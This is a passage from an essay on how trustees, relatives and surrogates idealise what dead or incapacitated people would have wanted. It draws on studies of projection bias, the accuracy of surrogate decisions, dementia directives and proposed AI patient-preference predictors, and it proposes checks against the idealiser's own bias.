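In the first study, 254 Americans answered questions about nine topics, from abortion to cola, and predicted how opinion on each would change. Among people who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91 per cent expected more Americans to share that view in twenty years. Among those who wanted it to be harder to get, 47 per cent expected the same shift, even though it went against their own view. This group was still much more likely than the first to expect opinion to move towards making abortion harder to get.

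Comparing the two sides' predictions is more informative than the headline figures, which give the percentage of participants who expected their own view to gain ground (85 per cent for same-sex marriage, for example). Support for same-sex marriage had been rising for years, so a supporter who expected it to keep rising might only have been following the news. But that doesn't as easily explain why supporters and opponents made different predictions from the same trend, as they did on all nine topics.

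In the second study, 602 people estimated what percentage of the survey's participants supported President Trump, and what percentage of such people would support him a year later. His supporters estimated 49 per cent at the time and 57 per cent a year later, while his critics estimated 37 and 29 per cent. About 35 per cent (213 of the 602) were supporters, so the critics' estimate of current support was close and the supporters' was too high. Both sides expected opinion to move their way. People have to guess more about the future than about the present, which leaves more room for their own views to affect the answer. There is at least as much room when they guess how a dead woman would have changed.

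In this study, the researchers also gave participants a financial motive by promising half of them a larger bonus if support for Trump rose, and the other half a larger bonus if it fell. The first group's expected bonuses implied a rise of about 8 percentage points and the second group's a fall of about 10, even though everyone could earn an extra dollar for being accurate. The method may exaggerate the effect, because people asked to guess the size of a bonus may be reluctant to guess zero. But Trump's supporters and critics still differed when they stood to gain from the same outcome, so political projection and the financial motive both seemed to affect the answers.

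A fourth study concerned the effect of rehearsing one's own arguments, which is close to Oesterheld's worry. After saying whether they preferred Apple or Android phones, 277 people wrote two or three sentences. Half explained why a sensible person might share their preference, and the other half explained why one might prefer the other system. In the first group, 85 per cent expected their favourite to be the more popular system in five years, compared with 70 per cent in the second. Because everyone wrote something, we can't tell whether defending their choice made people more confident or considering the alternative made them less so. Either way, a few sentences affected people's predictions, and an idealiser who spends weeks composing the case that would have persuaded her grandmother rehearses her own arguments much more than these participants did.

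In a study of 824 people in four countries, participants in China, Japan and the United Kingdom tended to expect their fellow citizens' political views to move towards their own, but the researchers found no significant effect in the Netherlands.

All of this is about what large numbers of people will think in future, and often they will think it because the population has changed. A conservative who expects her country to become more conservative may be counting on higher birth rates among conservatives rather than on persuasion. An idealiser instead has to predict how one particular person would have responded to facts or arguments. I still expect the bias to carry over, partly because we can't check the answer now in either case. Rogers and his co-authors also suggest that people who think they see the world accurately assume that those who disagree will discover the truth if they have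 the time. An idealiser can assume the same about the dead by imagining that they had more time.

### Imagining too little change

The studies discussed so far are about motives and projection. Research on how people imagine their own future tastes is more relevant to the third error, failing to grasp how different life is at another time.

In *You'll change more than I will*, by Renoult, Kopp and colleagues, 134 students with an average age of 19 were shown things that young people are supposed to like, such as chart music, and things that old people are supposed to like, such as bridge. They rated how much they liked each one now and how much they expected to like it at 70, from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). They then answered the same questions about an unnamed person of their own age and sex.

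The students expected their own liking for the youthful things to fall from 4.9 to 3.3, and the other person's to fall from 5.6 to 3.3. They expected their own liking for the old people's things to rise by about 0.7 points, and the other person's by about 1.3. The difference between the two patterns was large (a partial eta-squared of 0.37, where researchers often treat 0.14 as large). The students also thought even the other person, at 70, would like youthful things more than today's 70-year-olds do.

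*Predicting our own and others' future preferences* (Bauckham, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 67 young adults, who also predicted the preferences of a close friend or romantic partner. Participants expected their own liking for the old people's things to rise by 0.5 points, the friend's or partner's by 0.9 and the stranger's by 1.6. They expected liking for the youthful things to change about as much in the friend or partner as in themselves, and more in the stranger.

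Psychologists call this *presentism bias*, a tendency to interpret past and future selves in light of what one wants and knows now. But neither team followed the students for fifty years to check their predictions. Today's 70-year-olds may like jazz because they grew up with it, not because they are 70. In that case, a student who expects to be listening to the pop songs of her youth at 70 could well be right.

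If the pattern also holds for the past, people idealising someone they loved are more at risk of bias than people idealising a stranger. The conservationist's grandchildren would picture her as a slightly older version of themselves, whereas a trustee from the bank would expect her to be different. People may do better with their own earlier selves. Renoult and colleagues cite research in which adults expected to change little over the next ten years but reported having changed a good deal over the last ten. So a woman of forty may readily accept that she was a different person at seventeen, but she still has to use her forty-year-old mind to imagine how the girl would have answered.

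### When the idealiser may simply be right

An idealiser accused of projection can reply that she thinks her views are true and that people with better information tend to believe what is true, so she would expect the informed physician to agree with her about bloodletting. Agreement between an idealiser and the person she idealises doesn't prove bias by itself.

Even reasoning from oneself can be sensible. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that people who know nothing about others' opinions *should* treat their own as evidence. Suppose you have just learned a fact and changed your mind, and you have no idea what proportion q of people would do the same. If every value of q from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, you would have given the next person a one in two chance of reacting as you did. Counting yourself as one observation, the chance becomes

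∫q² dq ÷ ∫q dq = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Rogers and his co-authors cite Dawes on this point, and say that they did not test whether the differences they found in people's estimates of present opinion were real errors.

This argument justifies some projection, but not very much. If you have also heard how ten other people reacted to the fact, and only two of them changed their minds, the same reasoning puts the chance that the next person will change hers at 3 in 12 (25 per cent) if you leave yourself out and 4 in 13 (31 per cent) if you include yourself. The difference is small because your own reaction is only one of eleven. The argument also assumes that the next person comes from the same population as you do. For the conservationist, the relevant population is people who cared about forests as she did, and a grandchild who loves kittens isn't typical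 of them.

The defence that the idealiser's views are right works better for facts than for values, because correcting a past person's factual beliefs means giving them true ones. Suppose Oesterheld is right that wild animal suffering is terrible and that we should prevent it even if that means losing the forests. To conclude that the conservationist would have wanted this, he would also have to claim that reflection leads people to the moral truth, and that it would have done so in her case. Smith would accept something like the first claim, but many philosophers don't, and only evidence about her can support the second. Likewise, however certain we are that slavery is wrong, we can't conclude from that alone that the cotton planter would have rejected it on reflection.

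The environmentalists can offer the same defence. They think they are right about nature, and would explain Oesterheld's imagined conversion by saying that he had finally seen it properly. If everyone who idealises other people's values concludes that those people would have agreed with them, many of these conclusions must be false.

The survey about Jesus lets us quantify this. On a 100-point scale, liberals placed him at 27 on average and conservatives at 73. Wherever he would have been, the errors of the two averages add up to at least 46 points. If he would have been at 50, each average is wrong by 23. If he would have been at 27, the liberals' average is exactly right and the conservatives' is wrong by 46. This assumes that a present-day Jesus would have had a definite position, and it doesn't tell us which group's average is further from it.

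So these studies can't refute any particular claim about what a past person would have wanted. But they do give us less reason to trust a claim because it seems obvious to the person making it, since it would probably have seemed obvious to her even if it were false. To find out how often such claims are wrong, researchers need people who can still say what they want, so they have studied hospital patients whose relatives may one day have to decide for them.

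## What surrogate decisions for patients show

When a patient is too ill to make her own decisions, a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, makes them for her. Medicine provides the best test we have of how well one person can judge what another would want, because researchers can check a surrogate's guesses while the patient can still answer for herself. They might ask a man whether he would want a ventilator if he were in a coma, ask his wife separately what he would say, and compare the answers.

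### What a surrogate is supposed to do

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* sets out an order of standards for surrogates that the law in many Western countries roughly follows. If the patient wrote an advance directive, the surrogate should follow it. If not, the surrogate should use *substituted judgement* and decide as the patient would have. A surrogate who knows too little about the patient's preferences to do that should apply the *best-interests standard* and choose what is best for the patient.

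The last two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness who has always refused blood on religious grounds is unconscious and will die without a transfusion. Under substituted judgement, his wife should refuse it for him. Under the best-interests standard, most doctors would probably tell her to accept it, because he would otherwise lose many years of life. Some legal systems combine the two. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to act in the patient's best interests but also to consider his past and present wishes, so his religion would still count.

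*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgement combines the question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances, if he were able to, with the moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. To answer that question, the surrogate imagines a patient who can think clearly about his illness but has the same values as before. This is close to asking what his informed preference would be, and it changes him far less than Yudkowsky's procedure would.

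Advance directives could save surrogates much of this work, but most people never write one. Those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes. For example, if a patient wrote that he refused "heroic measures", his daughter can't tell from the directive whether that includes a week of antibiotics.

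### Right about two times in three

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers about 151 imaginary situations. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, researchers asked patients to imagine being unable to decide for themselves, such as in a coma after a stroke, and to say whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which tries to restart a stopped heart. The surrogates then guessed the patients' answers without seeing them. In more than 90 per cent of the situations, the patient would have died without the treatment.

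Surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than other next of kin, and earlier discussions of the patient's preferences did not improve accuracy.

It is hard to say how good 68 per cent is. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, but the review did not find that, and someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would be right only half the time. The coin is a poor comparison, though. If nearly everyone wants a treatment, a stranger can do well by guessing that the patient wants it too. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called *kappa*:

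κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 if surrogates are always right and 0 if they are right only as often as they would be by giving the same mix of answers at random.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates predicted with 96 per cent accuracy whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates guessed "yes" 195 times. Random guesses in those proportions would agree with the patients about 95 per cent of the time, so kappa was only 0.18. A stranger who guessed "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time, more often than the surrogates.

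Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies of how well surrogates predicted patients' wishes about end-of-life care. They found a median accuracy of 71 per cent, not much higher than the earlier figure. About half the studies reported accuracy between 64 and 75 per cent.

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland thought their partners wanted with what the partners said. Between 35 and 81 per cent answered correctly, depending on the question. About 42 per cent were wrong about whether their partner cared about choosing where to die, but only 8 per cent were wrong about whether their partner cared about living without pain. They were most accurate, at 81 per cent, about whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment after losing the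 capacity to decide, with little hope of regaining it. But 95 per cent of participants said they would refuse it themselves, so a stranger who always guessed refusal would again have been right more often than the partners.

More than 80 per cent of the Swiss participants thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Their confidence was only weak evidence that they did. On 11 questions about the end of life, people who said they knew their partner's wishes very well got about 0.7 more answers exactly right than people who said they knew little.

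The evidence about discussing treatment in advance is less clear than the 2006 review suggests. Clayton's team found five articles in which planning or discussion improved surrogates' accuracy. In one, a 1998 study of 300 pairs, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of being right if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. But in a study of 2,750 couples, discussion made spouses less likely to say they didn't know, but no less likely to be wrong. Perhaps many of these couples had only made remarks like "I wouldn't want to be a vegetable", which leave most treatment questions unanswered.

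Surrogates may also misjudge a patient's wishes because they imagine the illness differently than the patient does. In an experiment with 14 pairs of patients and surrogates, all the surrogates who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted the patient's wishes correctly, compared with a third of those who just heard a description. The experiment was too small to settle much, but it suggests that surrogates make some errors because they don't know what the illness is like, rather than because they don't know the patient.

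### Whose wishes the wrong answers match

Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, asked surrogates what they would want for themselves and what they thought the other person would want. One study paired 60 college students with a parent each, and the other paired 361 elderly outpatients with the surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's, and most of their errors came from wrongly assuming that the other person agreed with them.

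In *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007), spouses also projected their own preferences onto their partners, whether or not the couple had discussed the subject. They were wrong about what their partners would want in 13 per cent of cases for a situation involving cognitive impairment, and in 26 per cent for one involving physical pain.

But Fagerlin's team also found that surrogates who projected were right more often than surrogates who guessed that the other person wanted the opposite of what they themselves wanted. This fits Dawes's argument that our own opinions are some evidence about other people's. A wife who realises that she tends to project would do better to look for evidence that her husband disagrees with her, such as what he said when his brother was on a ventilator, than to simply reverse her answer.

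A surrogate may also be influenced by what she wants for the patient, which may differ from what she would want for herself. In *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, Marks and Arkes (2008) studied surrogates' wrong predictions about seriously ill hospital patients. In 144 pairs, the surrogate wrongly predicted whether the patient wanted CPR, and 62.5 per cent of these errors matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. In 294 pairs, the surrogate wrongly predicted whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, and 88.4 per cent of these errors matched what the surrogate wanted.

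Each question had two possible answers, so about half the errors might have matched the surrogates' wishes by chance if those wishes had been evenly divided and unrelated to their predictions. By that standard, the result for CPR is fairly weak evidence and the result for pain is much stronger. Marks and Arkes call this projection too, but it could equally reflect a motive. A daughter who can't bear to watch her father suffer may sincerely say that he would choose relief over a longer life, even if she would choose the longer life for herself.

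An idealiser needs to know why people want things, and surrogates also have trouble with this. Clayton and colleagues describe a 2009 study of 267 patient-carer pairs in which carers generally knew which values were important to the patient but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24. In a 2019 study, surrogates underestimated how much patients cared about who looked after them, about not being a burden and about taking part in social activities.

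Even a surrogate who predicts correctly may not act on the prediction. According to *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, people expect others to take about the same risks as they would themselves, but they take fewer risks when deciding for others. So a son might expect his father to refuse a ventilator but ask for one anyway. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences.

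*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the accuracy studies to *The Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guess each other's answers. It argues that researchers have been so preoccupied with how often surrogates "get it right" that they have neglected how surrogates decide. That criticism applies to trustees too, because the conservationist's grandchildren could understand that she wanted her money spent on rainforests and still spend it on kittens.

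### Actual wishes and informed ones

All these studies judge surrogates by what patients said they wanted, and what patients say depends on what they believe. In 1994 the physician Donald Murphy and colleagues asked 287 older patients whether they would want CPR if their hearts stopped during an acute illness, and 41 per cent said yes. After the researchers told them that only 10 to 17 per cent of such patients survive to leave hospital, 22 per cent said yes.

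Suppose one of the patients who changed his mind has a wife who is a nurse. She knows how rarely CPR works, and predicts that he would refuse it. An accuracy study that recorded only his first answer would count her as wrong, although she was right about his informed preference. It would also give credit to a surrogate who guessed "yes" because they shared his mistake. So the figure of 68 per cent doesn't measure how well surrogates would idealise preferences.

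A closer test would ask patients the same question before and after they learned the relevant facts, and have their surrogates predict the second answer. This would still cover only what someone can learn in an afternoon, so it couldn't show how the patient's values would develop over years of reading and argument.

Patients also change their minds for reasons that nobody could have predicted. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their minds about end-of-life care. If that is right, a patient's earlier answer may be wrong about his later wishes nearly as often as his surrogate is, though the comparison is rough because researchers measured the two differently.

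I still expect trustees and descendants to do worse than surrogates. A surrogate has often lived with the patient for years, grew up in much the same world and is answering a specific question. The fellows of New College have none of these advantages when they ask what Wykeham would have wanted. They do have his statutes, which are much longer than most patients' instructions, but these help only as far as they explain his reasons.

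### Margo's two wishes

People with dementia present a different problem, because they can often say what they want even when it contradicts what they used to want. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student noticed that her place in the mystery she was reading changed unpredictably from day to day, but thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that, before her illness, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia and wanted to get better, the directive would conflict with her current wishes.

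Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Margo's *experiential interests* are in things she enjoys, such as music or a good lunch. Her *critical interests* are in what she thinks makes a life good as a whole, such as being independent or being close to her children. Dworkin thought she still had experiential interests but could no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so the opinions she held when she signed the directive were the ones that counted.

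Dworkin also thought that we let people decide for themselves because they are entitled to shape their lives by their own values, even if they do it badly. That favours the earlier Margo, who was able to do so. If the reason were instead that people usually know what is good for them, the directive would carry little weight, because Margo signed it before she knew what dementia would be like. He admitted that we might find it unforgivable not to save a woman who plainly enjoyed her life, but said that saving her would violate her autonomy.

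The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that Dworkin gave too much weight to directives and too little to patients as they are now. In her view, many people don't plan their lives as a coherent whole in the way he supposed, and people who sign directives may know very little about dementia. Drawing on Parfit's view of earlier selves, she also doubted whether the earlier Margo has authority over the later one if illness has left few psychological connections between them. Most importantly, Margo has interests now, and treatment would let her go on enjoying her days.

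An idealiser would want to know why Margo signed. If she thought dementia would make her frightened and miserable, she was wrong about her own case, and might have wanted treatment had she known more. But if she hated the thought of ending her life unable to recognise her children, learning that she would be cheerful might not have changed her mind, and might even have made the prospect worse. Dresser's point that people know little about dementia is therefore much stronger against some directives than against others.

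The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's assumption about what people with dementia have lost, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things and don't merely want them. If Margo is still ashamed when she snaps at a nurse, she has a view about how she ought to behave, and some of her critical interests may be as current as her everyday wants.

Most members of the public seem to side with the present patient. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, surveyed 1,445 Americans, none of them older than 51. Participants imagined that they, their best friend or a stranger had expressed a wish about treatment for a fatal illness and, many years later, had Alzheimer's and wanted the opposite. The percentages who would follow the later wish were:

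| Person with dementia | Refused treatment before, wants it now | Wanted treatment before, refuses it now |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% |

In most versions of the story, participants were more likely to follow the patient's later wish if they thought she was still her *true self*. Among those who read about a stranger, 75 per cent thought this when the patient was happy and wanted treatment, compared with 59 per cent when she was depressed and refused it. Both patients had lost the same mental abilities, so cognitive decline can't explain the difference. If surrogates judge the same way, they may take a patient's present wishes more seriously because she is cheerful.

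The survey doesn't show that beliefs about the true self caused people's choices. Someone who wanted to save the happy patient might have decided afterwards that she was still herself. Because the patient who wanted treatment was always happy, some participants may also have been considering her best interests rather than her authority to decide.

Participants were more willing to set aside other people's earlier wishes than their own. Toomey and colleagues conclude that surrogates may underestimate how often patients would have wanted their earlier wishes followed. This supports Dworkin only partly, because even when imagining their own future, 59 per cent of those who had refused treatment would let their later self have it.

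### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

Guessing that a patient would make the most common choice can sometimes be more accurate than asking the patient's relatives, so a computer with more information might do better still. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, tested the simplest version of this idea on 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. Predicting the most common choice for every patient was as accurate as asking the surrogate.

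In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed method, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with these people and estimate how likely he is to want a particular treatment. It might calculate that an 82-year-old Methodist widower has an 80 per cent chance of refusing dialysis.

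Critics object that this doesn't respect the widower's autonomy, because a decision about his treatment should reflect his own values, not what similar people tend to want. If he refused dialysis, it wouldn't be because he is an 82-year-old Methodist. The model would also make the same prediction for the one widower in five who wants every available treatment, unless it had information that set him apart. A defender can reply that a son who projects his own wishes onto his father isn't relying on the father's reasons either, and may be wrong more often.

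Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, try to meet the objection with a predictor for each individual. They propose starting with a large language model, an AI system trained on a great deal of text to produce text, and training it further on material from the patient's life, such as social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proponents' reply to their critics, describes the result as "akin to a 'digital psychological twin'". The model would predict what this particular widower would choose, and could also write out reasons for the choice.

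Those reasons could mislead his family. A language model can generate a fluent case for either decision in the widower's style, and that case may have little to do with how the model made its prediction. His children might find a page of text that sounds like their father much more convincing than "80 per cent", although it might be no more accurate.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects personalised predictors and proposes a different AI tool. One could defend the dilemma in its title by saying that if the widower wrote clearly about dialysis, his family can read what he wrote, and if he never mentioned it, they can't learn what he thought from his holiday posts. I think there are cases in between. He may have left thousands of messages about his wife's last illness that nobody has time to read, and a program could at least find the relevant ones.

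When a patient has written little about illness, the prediction will depend more on the model's general training. The model may then attribute to him opinions common in its training data, or a preference for caution that its developers encouraged. This would be much like projection, except that the views would not be those of anyone who knew him. His own posts could also mislead, since people don't usually share all their fears on social media.

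It is still unclear how well personalised predictors would work. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do, and the proponents describe their own predictor as "envisioned". A predictor has to work out what a patient wants when he hasn't said, but *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested the easier task of responding to values that a patient has stated. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each recommended treatment for imaginary patients and rated how aggressive the recommendation was. Some patients expressed no preferences, while others made statements such as that quality of life mattered more to them than length of life.

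In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors of patients' preferences, though some worried that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care or that they would be biased against minorities. The other five said they would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Surrogates commonly thought that they should determine how to make the decision, even if a predictor showed what the patient would have preferred.

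A predictor that was always right about patients' actual preferences would also reproduce their mistakes. One trained on the first answers from Murphy's patients would have predicted that about 41 per cent of similar people want CPR. Training it on their second answers would have lowered the figure to about 22 per cent. Developers could therefore predict *informed* preferences by surveying people who have learned the relevant facts, but they would first have to choose which facts to teach them.

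## Choosing how far to idealise

When a trustee imagines telling a dead donor one more fact, she may get closer to what the donor would have wanted, but she also gets another chance to bring in her own views. A small model can illustrate this trade-off, although nobody can measure a donor's wishes this precisely.

Suppose we can place every way of spending the donor's money on a single scale. Let s be his stated wish, t what he would want after improvements he would accept by his own standards, and v the idealiser's own view. Let b be the share of the gap between t and v that leaks into her answer. If b is 0, her views have no influence. If b is 1, she simply returns her own opinion. Her answer r is then

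r = t + b(v − t).

If she follows the stated wish, she misses t by |t − s|. If she idealises, she misses it by b|v − t|. So idealising helps only if

b < |t − s| ÷ |v − t|.

If a person's stated wish (s) is at 0, what they would have wanted had they known more (t) is at 4, and the interpreter's own view (v) is at 10, then following the stated wish gives an error of 4. When the interpreter idealises, her bias moves her a fraction b of the way from t to v. If b is 0.3, she arrives at 5.8, an error of 1.8, so idealising helps. If b is 0.8, she arrives at 8.8, an error of 4.8, so following the wish would have been better. The two errors are equal when b is two-thirds. In the survey about Jesus, the figure for people's reliance on their own politics was about 0.8, which is probably too high but suggests that b is not always small.

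The model combines projection and motive in b. It leaves out ignorance of the past person's time, which could move the answer in any direction, and it assumes the person had a definite t.

Even within the model, the idealiser can't tell whether she has helped, because she knows s, v and her own answer, but neither t nor b. Suppose her answer is 7. Perhaps t is 4 and bias has moved her answer half of the way from t to v, so she errs by 3, when keeping s would have meant an error of 4. Or perhaps t is 1 and bias has moved her answer two-thirds of the way, so she errs by 6, when keeping s would have meant an error of 1. Her answer might seem equally convincing to her in both cases, so she needs checks that don't rely on how convincing it seems.

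### Swapping places with an opponent

Oesterheld would not have accepted environmentalists winning him over with beautiful landscapes and calling the result his idealised values. His example suggests checking, before using a procedure on somebody else, whether you would accept it from an opponent who used it on you. To apply this check, an idealiser should describe her procedure without mentioning either side's values. For example, "show the conservationist films of animals being eaten alive" becomes "show the person the most upsetting films that favour the other side", which she may like less.

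Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about what others will do, but the check doesn't depend on superrationality. An idealiser who would call a procedure manipulation if an opponent used it can hardly claim that the procedure shows what the conservationist wanted.

Swapping places is good at exposing a one-sided choice of facts and experiences, but not an assumption that both sides share, such as a modern belief that Wykeham must have cared more about teaching than about prayers. It also fails with a zealot who would gladly submit to the procedure because she is sure that nothing could change her mind. If she only imagines her opponent, she supplies his answers herself, so she would learn more by giving the procedure to a real opponent and asking him what he thinks she would want after going through it.

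### Short distances and reversible acts

Yudkowsky's advice to human helpers was to stop where a friend would readily agree. This can keep b small, because at every step the idealiser decides what the imagined person concludes. Suppose that each step moves her answer a tenth of the remaining way towards her own view. After n steps,

b = 1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>,

which is 0.27 after three steps and 0.65 after ten. With gaps of 4 and 6, the eleventh step raises b to 0.69 and makes idealising worse than following the wish. Real steps won't all leak at the same rate, but a long chain of imagined reflection gives her more opportunities to steer than a short one does.

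A limit on distance rules out the long philosophical education that turns a cotton planter into a modern liberal. It still allows a single biased step, and it can leave a serious mistake uncorrected, as when the physician refuses to believe that bleeding kills his patients. An idealiser can also get round the limit by imagining that the donor readily agrees to a small change, and then that the changed donor agrees to another. To prevent this, she has to measure the distance from the man who actually lived.

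Another check is to require more evidence for doing something than for refraining. In the case of the physician's bequest, fairly modest evidence would be enough for the trustees to stop paying people to bleed the poor, but they would need more to spend the money on a nurse, and more still to send it abroad.

In the meantime the trustees can wait. Yudkowsky gave his imagined AI a similar rule for cases where people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory. The AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. The trustees could put the physician's money in the bank and publicly explain the difficulty.

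This rule protects the donor from an ambitious trustee with a weak argument, but it can hide the harm done by waiting. While the money sits in the bank, the poor of the parish have neither a nurse nor clean water. What counts as refraining is also sometimes unclear. If the trust has paid for bleeding every spring for a century, stopping is a change of policy, but carrying on means bleeding more people. It is more useful to ask which choice later trustees could reverse, since they can still spend money that their predecessors saved but can't bring back a species that the conservationist's grandchildren have wiped out.

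### The person's record, and someone to defend it

An idealiser could also restrict herself to evidence and arguments from the past person's own time. She would infer his aims only from what he wrote and did, and imagine him hearing only arguments that somebody had made by then. The planter could read the abolitionists of the 1850s, and the physician could hear about van Helmont's challenge, but neither would read a modern book on ethics.

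This is the best protection against ignorance of the period, and it also helps when a person's informed choice is unusual. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* cites a report that Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A relative who asked herself what she would want, or what most patients want, would probably have got his preference wrong, but his own remark settles the question.

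Most people leave no such remark on the question that matters. Their families may have thrown away embarrassing letters, and poor people in the past often left no letters at all. An idealiser can also quote selectively from a long record, as lawyers do with the history of a constitution. If she applied the rule to facts as well as aims, she would have to give up informed preferences, since nobody in 1650 knew what caused fevers. It makes more sense to take the person's aims from the record and use present-day medical knowledge, though she must then decide which of his beliefs were medical.

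The trustees could make selective quotation harder by appointing an advocate for the stated wish. The advocate would look for evidence that the donor meant what he said, had already considered the objection, or would have resented the proposed improvement. Otherwise, the only people looking for this evidence may be those who stand to gain from it, such as the heirs who wanted Senator Bacon's park. Hearing the other side might also make the trustees less confident, as having to write in favour of the system they disliked may have done for the phone users.

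But the advocate lives in the same century as the trustees, and if the wish disgusts everyone in the room, the advocate may argue for it feebly and lose. Defending s is also different from finding t. If an advocate argues for 0 and an idealiser argues for 10, a judge who splits the difference arrives at 5, which is close to 4 only by luck. The arrangement at least leaves a record, so outsiders can count how often the advocate wins. If the advocate never wins, the trustees are probably treating the role as a formality.

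### Acting on what several procedures agree about

An idealiser could try several procedures that differ in the order of the arguments or the choice of facts, and act only on the conclusions that all of them produce. This rules out conclusions that depend on an arbitrary choice, such as which moral puzzle the imagined person hears first.

Comparing the results of several procedures doesn't catch a bias that affects all of them. In the earlier example, the donor has t at 4 and the idealiser has v at 10. If she tries three procedures with b at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, she gets 8.2, 8.8 and 9.4. The answers agree closely, but all three are further from t than the donor's stated wish was.

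Agreement is better evidence when the people who reach it disagree about what they want themselves. Suppose that a second idealiser, whose own view is −2, studies the same donor, and that half the gap leaks into each answer. The first idealiser arrives at 7 and the second at 1. Neither can tell how biased she is, but somebody who knows both their views and both their answers can work it out:

b = (7 − 1) ÷ (10 − (−2)) = 0.5

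t = (7 − 0.5 × 10) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4.

This assumes that they read the same evidence and are equally biased. It also assumes that neither exaggerates, though both would have a reason to if they knew someone would correct their answers.

Trustees can apply the same idea to real disputes, even without numbers. They could ask a grandchild who loves kittens and an ecologist who loves forests to study the conservationist's papers separately. If both conclude that she would have stopped following the advice of an institute funded by timber companies, the trustees can be fairly confident. If only the grandchild concludes that she would have wanted the forest cleared, they should leave the forest alone.

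### A telephone to Archimedes

The grandchild and the ecologist may still share beliefs that nearly everyone alive today holds. Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) suggests a way to look for these. He imagines that Archimedes, the mathematician of ancient Syracuse, has invented a "chronophone" for talking to the present. To avoid anachronism, it transmits the way of thinking behind a caller's words rather than the words themselves. If you tell Archimedes that women should have the vote because your culture considers that wise, he hears that he should install a virtuous tyrant like Hiero II, because his own culture considers that wise.

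A cleverer caller might prepare a careful argument for equality before the law, starting from premises that any Greek would accept. Archimedes would hear an equally careful argument for the privileges of rich male landowners, because the caller chose the conclusion first and then looked for steps that led to it. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can have first turned against slavery by looking for arguments against it, because anyone who looks for such arguments in order to persuade people already opposes slavery.

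Idealisers often reason in the way the chronophone is designed to prevent. Someone who already knows that the planter ought to end up opposing slavery can easily imagine a series of conversations that gets him there. She can test her procedure by describing it as a general method and imagining a person from another century using it.

One way to idealise a dead person's preferences is to imagine them gradually adopting what decent people now believe, as Judge McLaughlin seems to have done with Stephen Girard. But people who use this method will attribute the conventions of their own time to the dead. In 1911, Senator Bacon could have applied it to a Quaker who campaigned against slavery in 1780, and concluded that the Quaker would be happy with segregated parks. Evidence from a trial can contradict the conventions of its time. If doctors in 1650 had chosen by lot which fever patients to bleed,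 a careful count of the deaths would have been evidence against bleeding even if everyone involved believed in it.

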